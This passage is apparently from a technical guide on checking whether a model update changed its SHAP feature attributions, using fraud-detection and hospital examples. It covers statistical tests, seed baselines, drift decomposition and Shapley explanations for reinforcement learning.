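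nDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

The score is 1 if the order has not changed, and it falls further when a feature with a high baseline attribution moves down the order. The service raises an alert below 0.9. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives a made-up example of a college-admissions model with baseline attributions of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. The order is completely reversed in the live data, but the score falls only to 0.69.

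The service compares one model's attributions on training data with its attributions on live data, but a gate could apply the same formula to an incumbent and a candidate. The bank's candidate would fail with a score of 0.65 or 0.57, depending on how the software orders two tied features, foreign card and new device. The night feature moves from last place to first.

The formula uses the order of the new attributions but not their sizes. Suppose another candidate had mean absolute values of 0.16 for the foreign card, 0.15 for night and 0.02 for the new device. Night would have gone from no influence to almost as much as the foreign card, but the score would be 0.97 and there would be no alert. The score also drops little when features with similar original attributions change places. If three features start at 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26, reversing their order gives a score of 0.97.

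When the service raises an alert, the log records one combined score for each output and names no feature, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, so somebody has to find out which feature's attribution moved. The service is closed to new customers as of 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says there will be no new features. AWS recommends open-source tools in its place and says they cover attribution drift. The migration guide has sections on data quality, model quality and bias, but none on attributions.

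### Testing whether the attributions differ

If the SHAP values are exact and both runs use the same background, any non-zero attribution difference proves, without a statistical test, that the two models differ. The tests below treat the reference cases as a random sample to estimate whether a difference would also appear in the wider stream of cases.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one feature at a time. For every value t, it compares the share of the incumbent's SHAP values at or below t with the candidate's share. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. *Explanation Shift* (2023) used this test on the SHAP values of a single fixed model to detect changes in its data.

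The test has a serious weakness when used to compare two versions, because it can miss changes in the attributions of individual cases. In the example where the effect of night reverses, half the payments have a SHAP value of +0.1 and half have −0.1 both before and after the update. The two distributions are identical and D is zero, although every payment's attribution has changed by 0.2. Testing each feature separately can also miss a change in how attributions combine within a case.

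Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole sets of attributions at once. It needs a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to two similar vectors and a low value to two dissimilar ones. If u and u′ are attribution vectors from the incumbent, and v and v′ are vectors from the candidate, then

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2 E[k(u, v)]

With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only when the two versions' attribution vectors have the same distribution. It can therefore detect changes in combinations of attributions that tests on single features miss. *TRACE* (2026), a framework for judging model replacements, uses MMD as one way to measure how far the input data have moved. When MMD is used to gate an update, it gives a single number that doesn't show which features caused the difference. The result also depends on the kernel's width,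 which sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar.

A third approach is to train a classifier to tell which version produced an attribution vector. If it does no better than 50% on held-out cases, it has found no difference. Reviewers can check which features the classifier used, which makes the result easier to investigate than an MMD. Both vectors from one case should go into the training set or both into the test set, because otherwise the classifier can learn about a test case from the other version's vector for that case.

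A classifier can tell the two versions' attributions apart with high accuracy even when the change is small. In the incumbent, the feature night has a SHAP value of exactly zero for every payment. If its value in a candidate were always 0.0001 or −0.0001, a classifier could separate the two versions perfectly.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the usual forms of the other two assume that the two sets of attributions are independent samples. At a gate they are paired, because both sets come from the same payments. A paired permutation test takes this pairing into account. The operator chooses a statistic, such as the mean attribution difference for night, and computes it. For each payment, the software then swaps the two versions' attributions with probability one half. It recomputes the statistic after going through all the payments, and does this perhaps 9,999 times. The p-value is the share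 of results, counting the original, that are at least as extreme as the original.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the two versions' attributions for a feature have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their mean difference is a tenth of what it would be if they were independent. The same swapping procedure gives valid p-values for MMD and for the classifier's accuracy.

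The test needs a statistic that can change when the old and new attributions are swapped. Swapping doesn't change the mean absolute difference, because |Δφᵢ| is the same in either order, so a permutation test on it would always return a p-value of 1. Swapping can change the mean signed difference, but when the effect of night reverses, the positive and negative differences cancel. The operator can avoid this by testing daytime and night-time payments separately.

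Several payments from one card, or several readings from one patient, are not independent, so the software should swap all of a card's payments or all of a patient's readings together. Patel took a similar precaution with repeated explanations of the same person, reducing them to one value before testing and resampling people rather than individual explanations to get confidence intervals.

### False alarms across features and updates

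A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20. If a team runs 36 independent tests, one for each feature, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. Tests on SHAP values are not independent, because the values for each case must sum to a fixed total, so the true figure will differ. But a gate that holds an update whenever any of 36 uncorrected tests is significant will probably hold most harmless updates.

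The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 36 features needs a p-value below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. Holm's method, which is never less powerful, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Both methods keep the probability of any false alarm below 5%, however the tests depend on one another. Patel used Holm's method for this reason.

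The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/36, and flags the k features with the smallest p-values. This suits a reviewer who wants a list of features to check and can tolerate an occasional false alarm. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related, and tests on SHAP values may not be.

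A cruder option is to count the features that fail. One of the sample pipelines that AWS recommends as a replacement for Model Monitor raises an alert when more than 30% of the input features have drifted. With 36 attribution tests, this rule would raise an alert only if at least 11 features were significant, which would almost never happen by chance alone. But it would also allow the release of a candidate in which one corrupted field dominated the score.

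Corrections within one update do not account for repeating the test every night. A nightly gate with a false-alarm rate of 5% will hold about 18 harmless updates a year. If the team can tolerate only two, it should set the significance level for each night at about 0.0055. Limiting the number of false alarms per year is more practical than limiting the probability of ever raising one, which would require lowering the level with every update until the gate could detect only enormous changes.

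Repeated testing also causes more false alarms within a single trial. A team running a candidate in shadow will want to check the results every day and stop as soon as something is significant. If the team tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and it keeps rising with more tests.

Sequential tests allow the team to look at the results as often as it likes. One such test is a series of bets. Suppose the team starts with a stake of 1 and, for each payment, bets a fifth of its current stake that the candidate's attribution for night will be higher than the incumbent's. The stake is multiplied by 1.2 when the bet wins and by 0.8 when it loses. If wins and losses are equally likely, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore raise an alarm at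 20 and keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%, no matter when it stops. If the candidate's attribution is higher in 60% of payments, the stake takes about 150 payments to reach 20.

*WATCH* uses a more elaborate version of this idea to monitor deployed models. It adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful ones, while controlling false alarms. It tests for changes in the data, so a gate would have to modify the method to test attribution differences.

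### When a significant difference is trivial

Large reference sets cause another kind of unhelpful alarm, because they make very small differences statistically significant. For two samples of n cases each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant at the 5% level when its statistic D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is 0.136 with 200 cases per sample and 0.0086 with 50,000. A paired test is even more sensitive. If the attribution differences for a feature have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 10,000 payments, which a bank handles in minutes, are enough to make a mean difference of 0.001 significant.

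A small change in SHAP values can be statistically significant even without a large sample. In Patel's experiment with 120 people, dividing age into ten bands changed its SHAP value by a median of about 0.001, and the change was still significant after Holm's correction.

Nigenda and colleagues dealt with this problem in Model Monitor's tests for data drift. The user chooses a distance ε, and their versions of the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test check whether two distributions are further apart than ε, rather than whether they are identical. They note that with vast amounts of data, the statistical test becomes unnecessary and measuring the distance is enough. The same is true of attribution differences on a large reference set, so the remaining difficulty is choosing ε.

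### Retraining with new random seeds

The operator can find out how large a harmless difference in attributions can be by retraining the incumbent on its own data with a new random seed. Most training procedures use random numbers, for example to choose which cases each tree learns from, so the new model's attributions will usually differ from the incumbent's even though it contains no new information about fraud.

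Attributions can differ a lot between versions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. For pairs of correlated features, they checked which feature had the higher mean absolute SHAP value. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. Among datasets with 20 or more features, the figure was 93%.

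The order of features by importance can change between seeds because correlated features can substitute for one another. On a breast-tumour dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cells have a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed in 48% of comparisons between seeds. But in a set of 32,581 loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

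Some of these experiments changed the test cases as well as the seed, which overstates the seed's effect. When Caraker and colleagues kept the tumour test set fixed, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. The 23% figure is the relevant one for a gate, since attributions for both versions are computed on the same reference set.

Fraud data may show more instability than these averages because fraud cases are rare. In simulated data with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable. With one positive for every five negatives, all 20 were unstable. When one class is rare, the training procedure has less information for choosing between similar features.

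Individual explanations are unstable too. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with several correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model produced the explanation.

Rerunning the explainer on an unchanged model, as the previous section suggested, measures only the explainer's error, which can be much smaller than the variation between models trained with different seeds. Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, with a different background sample of 50 cases each time, and found that 11% of feature pairs were unstable. Across 20 networks trained with different seeds, 87% were unstable. An operator who used only the explainer's error as a baseline would flag nearly every retrain.

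To build a seed baseline, the operator retrains the incumbent 20 times with its original recipe and data, changing only the random seed. The operator explains each of the 20 models on the reference set and computes the same summary of its differences from the incumbent. If the update were no different from another change of seed, the candidate's summary would be the largest of the 21 with a probability of 1 in 21, just under 5%.

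This procedure also covers all 36 features with a single test. The operator divides each feature's mean absolute difference by its typical value among the 20 retrained models, and uses the largest ratio as the summary. The retrained models automatically reflect how the features' attributions move together. The 20 extra training runs may take too much compute to repeat every night, but the operator can reuse the same baseline until the training recipe or the data change substantially.

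A seed baseline can fail for some models. When Caraker and colleagues turned off random row and column sampling in XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, every seed produced the same attributions. The baseline would then be zero, and any change in attributions after an update would exceed it. The operator can instead retrain on random subsets of the original training data. In Caraker and colleagues' experiment, 50 models trained on different 80% subsets had 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when the data stayed the same and XGBoost sampled rows at random.

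*RoSHAP* (2026) similarly estimates the whole distribution of each feature's attribution from resampled data. It shows that the average attribution is approximately normally distributed under mild conditions, which reduces the number of models needed.

Resampling is the better baseline for an ordinary retrain, because the candidate differs from the old version in its training cases as well as its seed. Neither baseline guarantees that the variation is harmless, since some of the retrained models may perform worse than others. The operator should compare them on labelled cases before treating them as acceptable.

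The results on correlated features suggest adding up the attributions of each correlated group before comparing versions. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 within groups, features from the same group changed order in 48% of comparisons, and features from different groups in fewer than 2%. Adding up the attributions would hide a shift from cell perimeter to cell area but still show a shift from cell size to cell texture.

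Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models to get a stable feature ranking. This is less useful for deciding whether to deploy an update, because the operator needs to check one particular model and the average describes what the training recipe tends to produce.

Small changes can also add up. In another simulation, Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times, adding a little noise to the data each time. The rank correlation with the original attributions was 0.65 after 10 rounds and 0.18 after 31. A gate that compares each candidate only with the previous version could pass every step. Also comparing candidates with an older, fixed version would reveal the accumulated change.

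*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that comparing two explanations does not explain a change in behaviour. In its example, an update lowered a language model's score for a behaviour from 29.0% to 10.8%. The analysis traced part of the fall to one layer, where an intervention brought the score back up to 22.6%, and used a placebo control to rule out general drift. For a fraud model, retraining with new seeds serves as the placebo control. The rest of the objection applies less strongly to SHAP, because subtracting the old model's SHAP values from the new model's gives the SHAP values of the change in score. These differences still describe the two models' calculations and do not identify what in the training data caused the change.

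### Showing that two versions are close enough

A significance test with too few cases can miss a real difference between the candidate's attributions and the incumbent's. Releasing any candidate whose attributions are not significantly different is therefore a mistake, because under that rule candidates pass more easily as the reference set gets smaller.

In an equivalence test, the operator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable. The candidate fails unless the data rule out anything larger. To check this, the operator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the mean difference and passes the candidate only if the whole interval lies within the margin. A candidate whose true difference is at or beyond the margin then has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

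Suppose the margin for one feature is 0.02 and the attribution differences have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Cases | Mean difference | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | −0.007 to 0.027 | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.006 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.048 to 0.052 | Yes | No |

A gate based on significance would release the first candidate and hold the second. The equivalence test correctly does the opposite, because the first candidate's true difference could easily be above 0.02, while the second candidate's is almost certainly below 0.01.

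Positive and negative differences can cancel in a mean, so a margin on the mean absolute difference is safer. Only the upper end of the interval then matters. The operator also has to show equivalence for every feature before releasing the candidate. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a wrong release requires every test to pass, including the one for a feature that has really changed. However, good candidates fail more often as the number of features grows, unless the reference set is large.

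The seed baseline is a reasonable starting point for the margin. If 95% of harmless retrains change a feature's mean absolute SHAP value by less than 0.015, a margin of 0.005 would reject most of them. A margin of 0.1 might let through a change large enough to move many payments across the alert threshold. The baseline measures how much variation the operator already accepts whenever it retrains, but not how much change in a particular feature would harm customers or patients.

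## Did the data change, or did the system change?

Attributions charted over time are harder to interpret than attributions compared on a fixed reference set. Attribution drift, a change over time in the distribution of attributions, has three possible causes: the cases changed, the model changed, or someone changed the background set.

Suppose a new device always adds 0.4 to a fraud score, and 10% of payments come from new devices, both in the live traffic and in the background set. The SHAP value for that feature is then 0.36 for a payment from a new device and −0.04 for any other payment, and the mean absolute value is 0.072. If the share of new devices in the live traffic rises to 30%, the mean absolute value rises to 0.136. It also rises to 0.136 if the share rises to 30% in the background set instead. With both shares still at 10%, a retrain that raised the effect of a new device from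 0.4 to about 0.76 would produce the same figure. A chart of mean absolute SHAP values would show the same increase for this feature in all three cases, although the model changed only in the last.

### Explaining both versions on old and new data

To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the update, the operator can fix the background set and explain each version twice, once on saved old cases and once on recent ones. Suppose the four runs give these mean absolute SHAP values for one feature:

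| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| New model | 0.31 | 0.40 |

A chart of the live system would show only the rise from 0.20 to 0.40. The share of that rise attributed to the data depends on whether the data or the system changes first.

| Order of changes | Due to the data | Due to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Data first, then update | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Update first, then data | 0.09 | 0.11 |
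| Average | 0.075 | 0.125 |

The average is the Shapley formula again, with the data and the update as the two players. The two orders differ by 0.03 because the new model's attributions respond more to the change in the data than the old model's do, and averaging splits that 0.03 equally between the data and the update.

The four separate values are more useful at a gate than their average. The candidate will process recent cases, so the operator should look first at the 0.14 difference between the versions on new data. If that difference were much larger than the one on old data, the candidate might have learned something specific to the recent cases, such as a faulty batch of records. The table can also reveal effects that cancel out. If the change in data raised a feature's attribution by 0.06 and the update lowered it by the same amount, the live chart would stay flat.

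Within each column, both versions score the same cases, so the paired tests described earlier can be used. The old and new data contain different cases, so a comparison along a row needs a test for independent samples, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and has more sampling error. The recent cases should be ones the candidate was not trained on, because models often give more extreme scores to their own training cases.

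The two effects are not fully separate because the model is retrained on new data. A change in customers' behaviour can therefore move the attributions twice, first through the cases and then through the model's new weights. Part of the 0.125 may also come from differences in the random seed.

### A fraud model with and without retraining

Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, used a design close to this one on synthetic card payments from January 2019 to December 2020. Wu trained a boosted-tree model on the first three months and used it, unchanged, to explain payments from each of the next 21 months. In a second run, Wu retrained the model every month on all the data so far before explaining that month's payments.

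For each month, Wu averaged each feature's absolute SHAP values over up to 2,000 payments and converted the averages to shares of the total. Wu used the Jensen–Shannon distance, normally the square root of the divergence defined earlier, to measure how far the shares moved from one month to the next, and Kendall's tau to compare each month's feature ranking with the first month's. Tau is the share of feature pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

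| Payments explained | Mean distance, fixed model | Mean distance, retrained | Lowest tau, fixed model | Lowest tau, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Fraud only | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

For all payments together, the attributions moved three times as far with monthly retraining as with the fixed model. In the worst month, about 15% of feature pairs had changed order with retraining, compared with 1.5% for the fixed model. An operator who took every movement in this system's attributions for a change in customer behaviour would often have been wrong.

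The results do not show exactly how much of the change came from retraining. Wu did not run the later models on the earlier months, and Jensen–Shannon distances are not additive, so subtracting 0.012 from 0.037 does not give the effect of the updates. Wu used path-dependent TreeSHAP, so retraining also changed the equivalent of the background set. Wu reports no confidence intervals and no seed baseline to show how much of the movement was random.

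Wu instead concludes from the table that a chart of all traffic can hide movement among the frauds. With the fixed model, attributions for fraud moved almost five times as far as those for all payments. Some of that gap is probably sampling noise, because each month had only 258 to 592 frauds. When Wu raised the cap on the sample of all payments from 1,000 to 2,000, the mean distance fell from 0.017 to 0.012, as it would if the movement were pure noise. On the same trend, a sample of 400 ordinary payments would give about 0.027. That is still only half the figure for fraud, so Wu's conclusion may well hold, but the difference is smaller than it looks.

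To chart attributions for fraudulent payments separately, the operator has to wait for fraud labels. The highest-scoring 1% of payments can be charted immediately, but a new model selects different payments, so their average attributions can change even if no individual payment's attributions do. At a gate, the operator can avoid this by pooling the top 1% from each version and computing both versions' SHAP attributions for every payment in the pool.

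Other comparisons of fixed and retrained models give mixed results. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the five most important features of a fixed model held 18% of the total attribution in the first time window and 17% in the fourth. The share ranged from 15% to 17% for the retrained models, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the passage of time. But *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026), a study of an industrial model that predicts a flue-gas measurement, found almost the same feature order after successive updates, despite data drift and concept drift. The sizes of the attributions varied between updating methods.

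### When the model stays fixed

*Explanation Shift* studies the top row of the two-by-two table, where the model is fixed and the data change. An explanation shift occurs when the model's attributions for new cases are distributed differently from its attributions for cases like those it trained on. To detect one, Mougan and colleagues apply the classifier test to old and new attribution vectors. They measure the classifier's success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random new case above a random old one. A classifier that only guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

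With a fixed background, any change in the distribution of scores also changes the distribution of attributions, because the attributions sum to the score minus the base value. But the attributions can change even when the distribution of scores does not, as in one of the paper's examples. A model adds two inputs, x₁ and x₂. In the old data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The scores have the same distribution as before, so a monitor that tracked only scores would miss the change. However, the average SHAP value of x₁ has risen from 0 to 1, and that of x₂ has fallen from 0 to −1.

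Attributions can also stay stable when the data changes in ways that do not affect the model's output. When Mougan and colleagues shifted an input that was unrelated to the target, a test on that input detected drift, but tests on the scores and attributions did not.

In another experiment, the target was the product of two inputs plus a little noise, and the correlation between the inputs rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each sample, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the separate inputs found no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on their SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. However, if a model has learned the product exactly, each input's SHAP value is half the score, so a test on the scores would have detected the change just as well.

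*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives a fuller account that supports this. In a similar experiment with an extra input, the correlation between the inputs rose in steps. The explanation-shift measure tracked this rise with a correlation of 0.99, but a simple distance between the old and new scores did nearly as well, at 0.97. The nDCG ranking score used by SageMaker reached only 0.52.

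Mougan Navarro trained models on real income data that excluded one ethnic group, then added that group to the new cases in increasing proportions. Explanation shift tracked the proportion with a correlation of 0.98. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the raw inputs, which doesn't use the model, did about as well, with a correlation of 0.99.

The attributions were more useful for finding out what had changed. Mougan Navarro trained models on Californian census data from 2014 and tested them on data from every state in 2018. For income, California had changed least and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly in the attributions for place of birth. For employment, the AUC was below 0.60 in most states, and Puerto Rico again stood out, this time because of citizenship and military service. The population was the same in both tasks, but different features mattered because the models used them differently,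 which a test on the inputs alone could not have shown.

The size of the shift also depended on the model. Very simple decision trees, with one or two levels of splits, were unaffected by a new group that clearly changed the attributions of more complex models. The reason to explain both versions on the new data is that the candidate may respond to drift differently from the old model.

Mougan Navarro also ran one experiment that held the inputs fixed and changed the model. One model learned a target of x₁²x₂ and the other a target of x₁x₂², from inputs with identical distributions. The distributions of inputs, targets and scores matched, and only the attributions differed. This experiment is much closer to what happens at a gate after concept drift, but training the second model required labels. Without new labels, the method cannot detect concept drift, and Mougan Navarro states that it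 cannot predict a loss of accuracy either.

Stable attributions are weak evidence that nothing has changed. In *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk study, the feature rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a Spearman correlation of 0.996, although the population stability index of one input had reached 0.33. The drift may have had little effect on the model, or a ranking may be too coarse to show the effect. *FMMO* (2026) also reports a test in which the leading TreeSHAP features barely changed while a separate drift detector raised an alert for every batch of data. In another of its tests, the ranking did change.

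### An emergency department during COVID-19

In an early study, *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) tracked a fixed model's attributions through a much larger disruption. They used records of 82,402 visits to the emergency department at Southampton General Hospital between April 2019 and April 2020. They trained a boosted-tree model on the first 40,309 visits to predict whether a patient would be admitted, then tested it on 37,367 later visits before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 and 4,726 visits after it began.

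The model's AUC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 afterwards. Its average precision rose, but only because a larger share of patients needed admission. At a threshold that caught 75% of admissions, the model raised more false alarms about patients who went home.

Duckworth and colleagues charted each feature's weekly share of the total absolute SHAP value. They used shares because the higher admission rate had made the SHAP values larger overall. Three features gained importance: breathing rate, the way the patient arrived, and the "triage discriminator", a detailed sub-category of the patient's complaint. Two broader descriptions of the complaint lost importance, as did the number of other illnesses.

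The model had not changed, so the cause had to be in the patients or the records. Fewer people were walking in with minor injuries, and staff were measuring vital signs more often. The hospital's software also had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and recorded specific symptoms, such as low blood oxygen, in the discriminator field. The attributions drew attention to this change in record-keeping, which the AUC could not have identified.

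Duckworth and colleagues suggest that such a chart could prompt retraining before accuracy falls. In the first weeks of March, the attributions had already shifted, but the weekly AUC had not clearly dropped. However, the importance of breathing rate had also risen in December 2019, probably because of influenza, and the model kept performing normally. A rule that triggered retraining after such a rise would have raised a false alarm that winter. Data from one hospital and one pandemic are not enough to estimate how often false alarms would occur.

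Duckworth and colleagues also propose a way to recognize concept drift. If accuracy falls while the attributions stay the same, the relation between features and outcomes has probably changed. This inference is sound for a fixed model if the attribution summary is detailed enough, but measuring accuracy requires labels. It also doesn't help when accuracy and attributions change together, as they did here. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that they could not formally detect concept drift.

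### When the background moves too

All of these comparisons depend on a stable background, but an old background can become unrepresentative as time passes. Suppose a fraud score rises by 0.001 for every euro spent, and inflation raises the average payment from €80 to €100. An average €100 payment now has a SHAP value of +0.02 for its amount against the old background, as if it were unusually large. If the background is updated with recent payments, that SHAP value returns to zero and the base value rises by 0.02.

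*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (Shivogo, 2025) compared SHAP values computed against a static background with values computed against a sliding window of recent borrowers, for example those from the last six months. It used a lending dataset built to mirror economic changes between 2015 and 2024. Shivogo retrained a boosted-tree model each year on all previous years and tested it on the next.

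With the static background, Kendall's tau between successive years' feature rankings ranged from 0.758 to 0.912. The overlap between successive top-ten lists, measured as in Delta-Audit, ranged from 0.818 to 1. Shivogo found that, of three adaptive methods, the sliding background improved stability most consistently. The gain seems modest, since the adaptive methods' summary tau of about 0.89 lies within the range for the static background. The sliding background also made the results less sensitive to the number of background cases.

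Shivogo treats greater stability as an improvement. It may well be one for a lender explaining decisions to customers, because applicants want to know how they compare with other current applicants. But stability can be a defect for an operator trying to detect change. In the example from *Explanation Shift*, where two inputs swap ranges, the average SHAP values move by +1 and −1 against the old background. Against a background drawn from the new data, both inputs' SHAP values have exactly the same distributions as before the swap, and the base value is still 2, so neither shows that anything changed.

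Treating the background as a third factor turns the two-by-two table into eight runs, with six possible orders for changing the factors. In the new-device example, if a retrain raises the effect of a new device from 0.4 to 0.6 while new devices rise from 10% to 30% of both the traffic and the background, the mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0.072 to 0.252. Averaged over the six orders, about 0.063 of that rise comes from the update and 0.059 each from the traffic and the background. About a third of the apparent change would therefore come from the operator's choice of background.

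Keeping the background fixed is simpler. An operator can use one fixed background for charts over time and a recent one to explain individual alerts to investigators. If the fixed background becomes too outdated to use, the operator should explain the same month's cases against both the old and new backgrounds before switching. The difference between the two sets of attributions is the jump that the switch will cause in the chart.

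### Tracing a change in scores to groups of cases

Even with everything else fixed, it may be hard to tell from a SHAP chart what changed in the data. A rise in the attribution for new devices could mean that more payments come from new devices, or that new devices now appear more often with foreign cards. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), a method from the bank J.P. Morgan, applies the Shapley formula to changes in the data instead of to the features of a case. When a fixed model's average score moves, the method divides the movement among changes in the make-up of the cases.

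The small fraud model used earlier is equivalent to a decision tree in which domestic cards score 0.1, foreign cards on familiar devices score 0.5, and foreign cards on new devices score 0.8. Suppose the share of foreign cards rises from 50% to 70%, and the share of new devices among foreign cards rises from 50% to 80%. The average score then rises from 0.375 to 0.548. If the share of foreign cards changes first, it adds 0.110 and the change in devices adds 0.063. If the share of new devices changes first, it adds 0.045 and the change in cards adds 0.128. Averaged over the two orders, the change in cards adds 0.119 and the change in devices adds 0.054. The method needs no background set, because it uses only the proportions in the old and new data.

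Most fraud models combine hundreds of trees. Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree in such a model separately, add an "unexplained" term for changes that its splits do not capture, and report the tree with the smallest unexplained term. In a forest of 100 trees trained on tumour data, that term ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% of the change in the average score. For other kinds of model, such as neural networks, they grow a separate tree designed to keep the unexplained term small.

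Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 differences between US states and years in census data. Using only seven proportions each time, the method left less than 6% of the change in score unexplained, on average, for every type of model. This was an easier problem than monitoring a deployed system, because each model had trained on cases from both populations. They also warn that the unexplained term is not guaranteed to be low, and that the separate tree used for a neural network may split on a feature that the network does not use.

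ShapShift explains a change in the average score, so it has nothing to explain when opposite changes cancel, as in the example with the swapped ranges. It also covers only one model at a time, but an operator could use it at a gate by applying the same splits to the incumbent and the candidate, then checking whether the candidate's average score responds much more strongly than the incumbent's to the same change in traffic. Someone would still have to find out why the traffic changed. A rise in foreign cards could come from tourists, a fraud ring, or an error in the card-country field.

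## How does the check work when the system learns which actions to take?

A fraud model scores every payment that arrives, whichever version is in use. But when a system chooses actions, such as where to send a patrol boat, an update changes both its decisions and the situations in which it makes them. Either change can change the SHAP attributions.

Developers often train these systems by reinforcement learning. At each step the program, or agent, observes a state, which is a list of features such as the boat's position and the locations of nearby ships. It picks an action and receives a reward, a number that might be positive for reaching a suspicious ship and slightly negative for each minute of fuel used. The return is the sum of all future rewards, usually discounted so that later ones count less. The policy gives the probability π(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and training adjusts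 the policy to raise the expected return.

### Three outputs to explain

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things that an operator might want to explain. Behaviour is the probability of an action. The outcome is the return that the agent can actually expect. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer. Each one is a separate Shapley game with the state's features as the players, and the games differ only in v(C), the output when the agent or observer knows only the features in the set C:

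| Target | v(C) |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The average of π(S, a) over states S that match s on the features in C |
| Outcome | The expected return from s if the agent knows only C whenever it is in s, and acts normally everywhere else |
| Prediction | The average estimated return over states that match s on the features in C |

The averages run over the states that the policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them.

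The framework's main example is a self-driving car that passes two junctions, each with a sign. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows the signs. It receives a reward of −1 for each turn and 10 for reaching the destination. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip.

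| Junction | Output | Both features known | Neither known | Value for direction | Value for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Outcome | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Prediction | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Outcome | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | Prediction | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

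At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect the return. At the second, a car that could not observe the sign would turn the wrong way half the time, and its expected return would fall to 4, the average of 9 and −1. The prediction values are negative at the first junction because a car there has further to go than average.

An update that changed how the car read the first sign would therefore change the car's behaviour attributions without affecting the result of any trip. Outcome attributions are closer to what an operator cares about, but harder to compute because they require estimating what would happen after each altered decision.

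Direction and distance get equal credit because the table uses the conditional definition of an absent feature, and either one alone identifies the junction. Beechey and colleagues prefer this definition, partly because most neural networks use every input to some degree anyway. The framework also works with interventional values, and the earlier argument for using them at a gate still applies.

Mixing up the three targets can give a useless explanation. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. The estimated return is therefore zero in every position, and so is every prediction attribution. But in a position where the agent must block a line, the opponent's two marks have the highest outcome attributions. Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies applied SHAP to the estimated return, which in this game would not explain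 how the agent plays.

Another mistake is to explain the number assigned to the chosen action. If "up" is 1 and "right" is 4, averaging them gives 2.5, which is not an action. Explaining the actions' probabilities avoids this problem. For a continuous action, such as a rudder angle, the framework explains the policy's average action instead.

### Approximating the values while the agent changes

Computing exact values requires averaging over the states for every set of features. The largest game for which Beechey and colleagues did this was a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduced a faster method, FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the values.

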